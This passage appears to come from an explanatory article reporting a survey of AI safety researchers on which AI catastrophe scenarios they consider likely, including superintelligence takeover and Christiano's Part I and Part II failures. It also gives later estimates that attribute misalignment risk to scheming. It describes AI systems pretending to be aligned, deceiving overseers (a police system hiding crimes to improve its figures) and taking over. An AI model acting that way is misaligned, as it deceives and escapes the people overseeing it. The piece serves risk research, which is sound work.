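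The survey then asked respondents to assume that such a catastrophe had happened and to estimate the probability of each cause: a single superintelligence, Part I, Part II, a war made possible by AI, deliberate misuse, or "other". The median for each of the five named scenarios was between 10 and 12.5 percent, and the median for "other" was 20 percent. The mean was 18 percent for Part I and 16 percent each for Part II and the single superintelligence.

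Respondents disagreed a lot despite these similar averages. Every scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70 percent or more, while 64 percent of respondents gave 10 percent or less to each of at least three scenarios. Respondents rated their confidence from 0 (choosing at random) to 6, and the median was 2. Astral Codex Ten also noted that people were slightly more likely to worry about their own field, with policy researchers more concerned about war and misuse.

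The survey is better evidence that by 2020 many AI safety researchers no longer treated one machine's sudden takeover as the obvious danger. Sixty-nine percent of respondents had lowered their estimate of how likely the single-superintelligence scenario was since entering the field, although some may have done so because they came to expect a different catastrophe first.

The survey provides much less evidence about structural failure, because respondents could not rate the Production Web or gradual disempowerment. Some may have meant similar ideas when they chose "other", but most of the scenarios they described there had no public write-up. The definition of Part I also excluded cases in which Part II or the single superintelligence scenario occurred. Christiano expected Part I to end in a robot takeover, so a respondent who agreed with him might have assigned much of Part I's probability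 to Part II.

Two later estimates concern only catastrophes caused by misalignment. Ryan Greenblatt, who researches how to control AI systems that might be misaligned, attributed about half of this risk to scheming, in which a system pretends to be aligned while pursuing other aims. Greenblatt attributed the other half to failures more like Part I and to sudden failures by systems pursuing whatever had led to reward in training. Greenblatt expected that control methods would make failures like Part I, where people cannot understand what AI systems are doing, a larger share of the remaining risk, and thought these failures were relatively hard to work on in advance.

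One of the DeepMind researchers, replying to the commenter who favored Part I, guessed that such a catastrophe was about 20 times as likely to involve explicit deception as not. Greenblatt's even split divides the risk differently, by whether the AI systems are scheming. A police system that knowingly hides crimes to improve its figures is deceiving people explicitly, even if it has no larger plan to gain power. Much of Part I could therefore count as deceptive in the DeepMind researcher's estimate and as non-scheming in Greenblatt's.

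Whether more of the risk comes from one system or from many may also depend on how fast AI improves. A commenter on Critch's post argued that slow progress greatly reduces the danger from a single system but reduces the danger from competing systems much less. On this view, if progress were slow enough, failures involving many systems would make up most of the risk.
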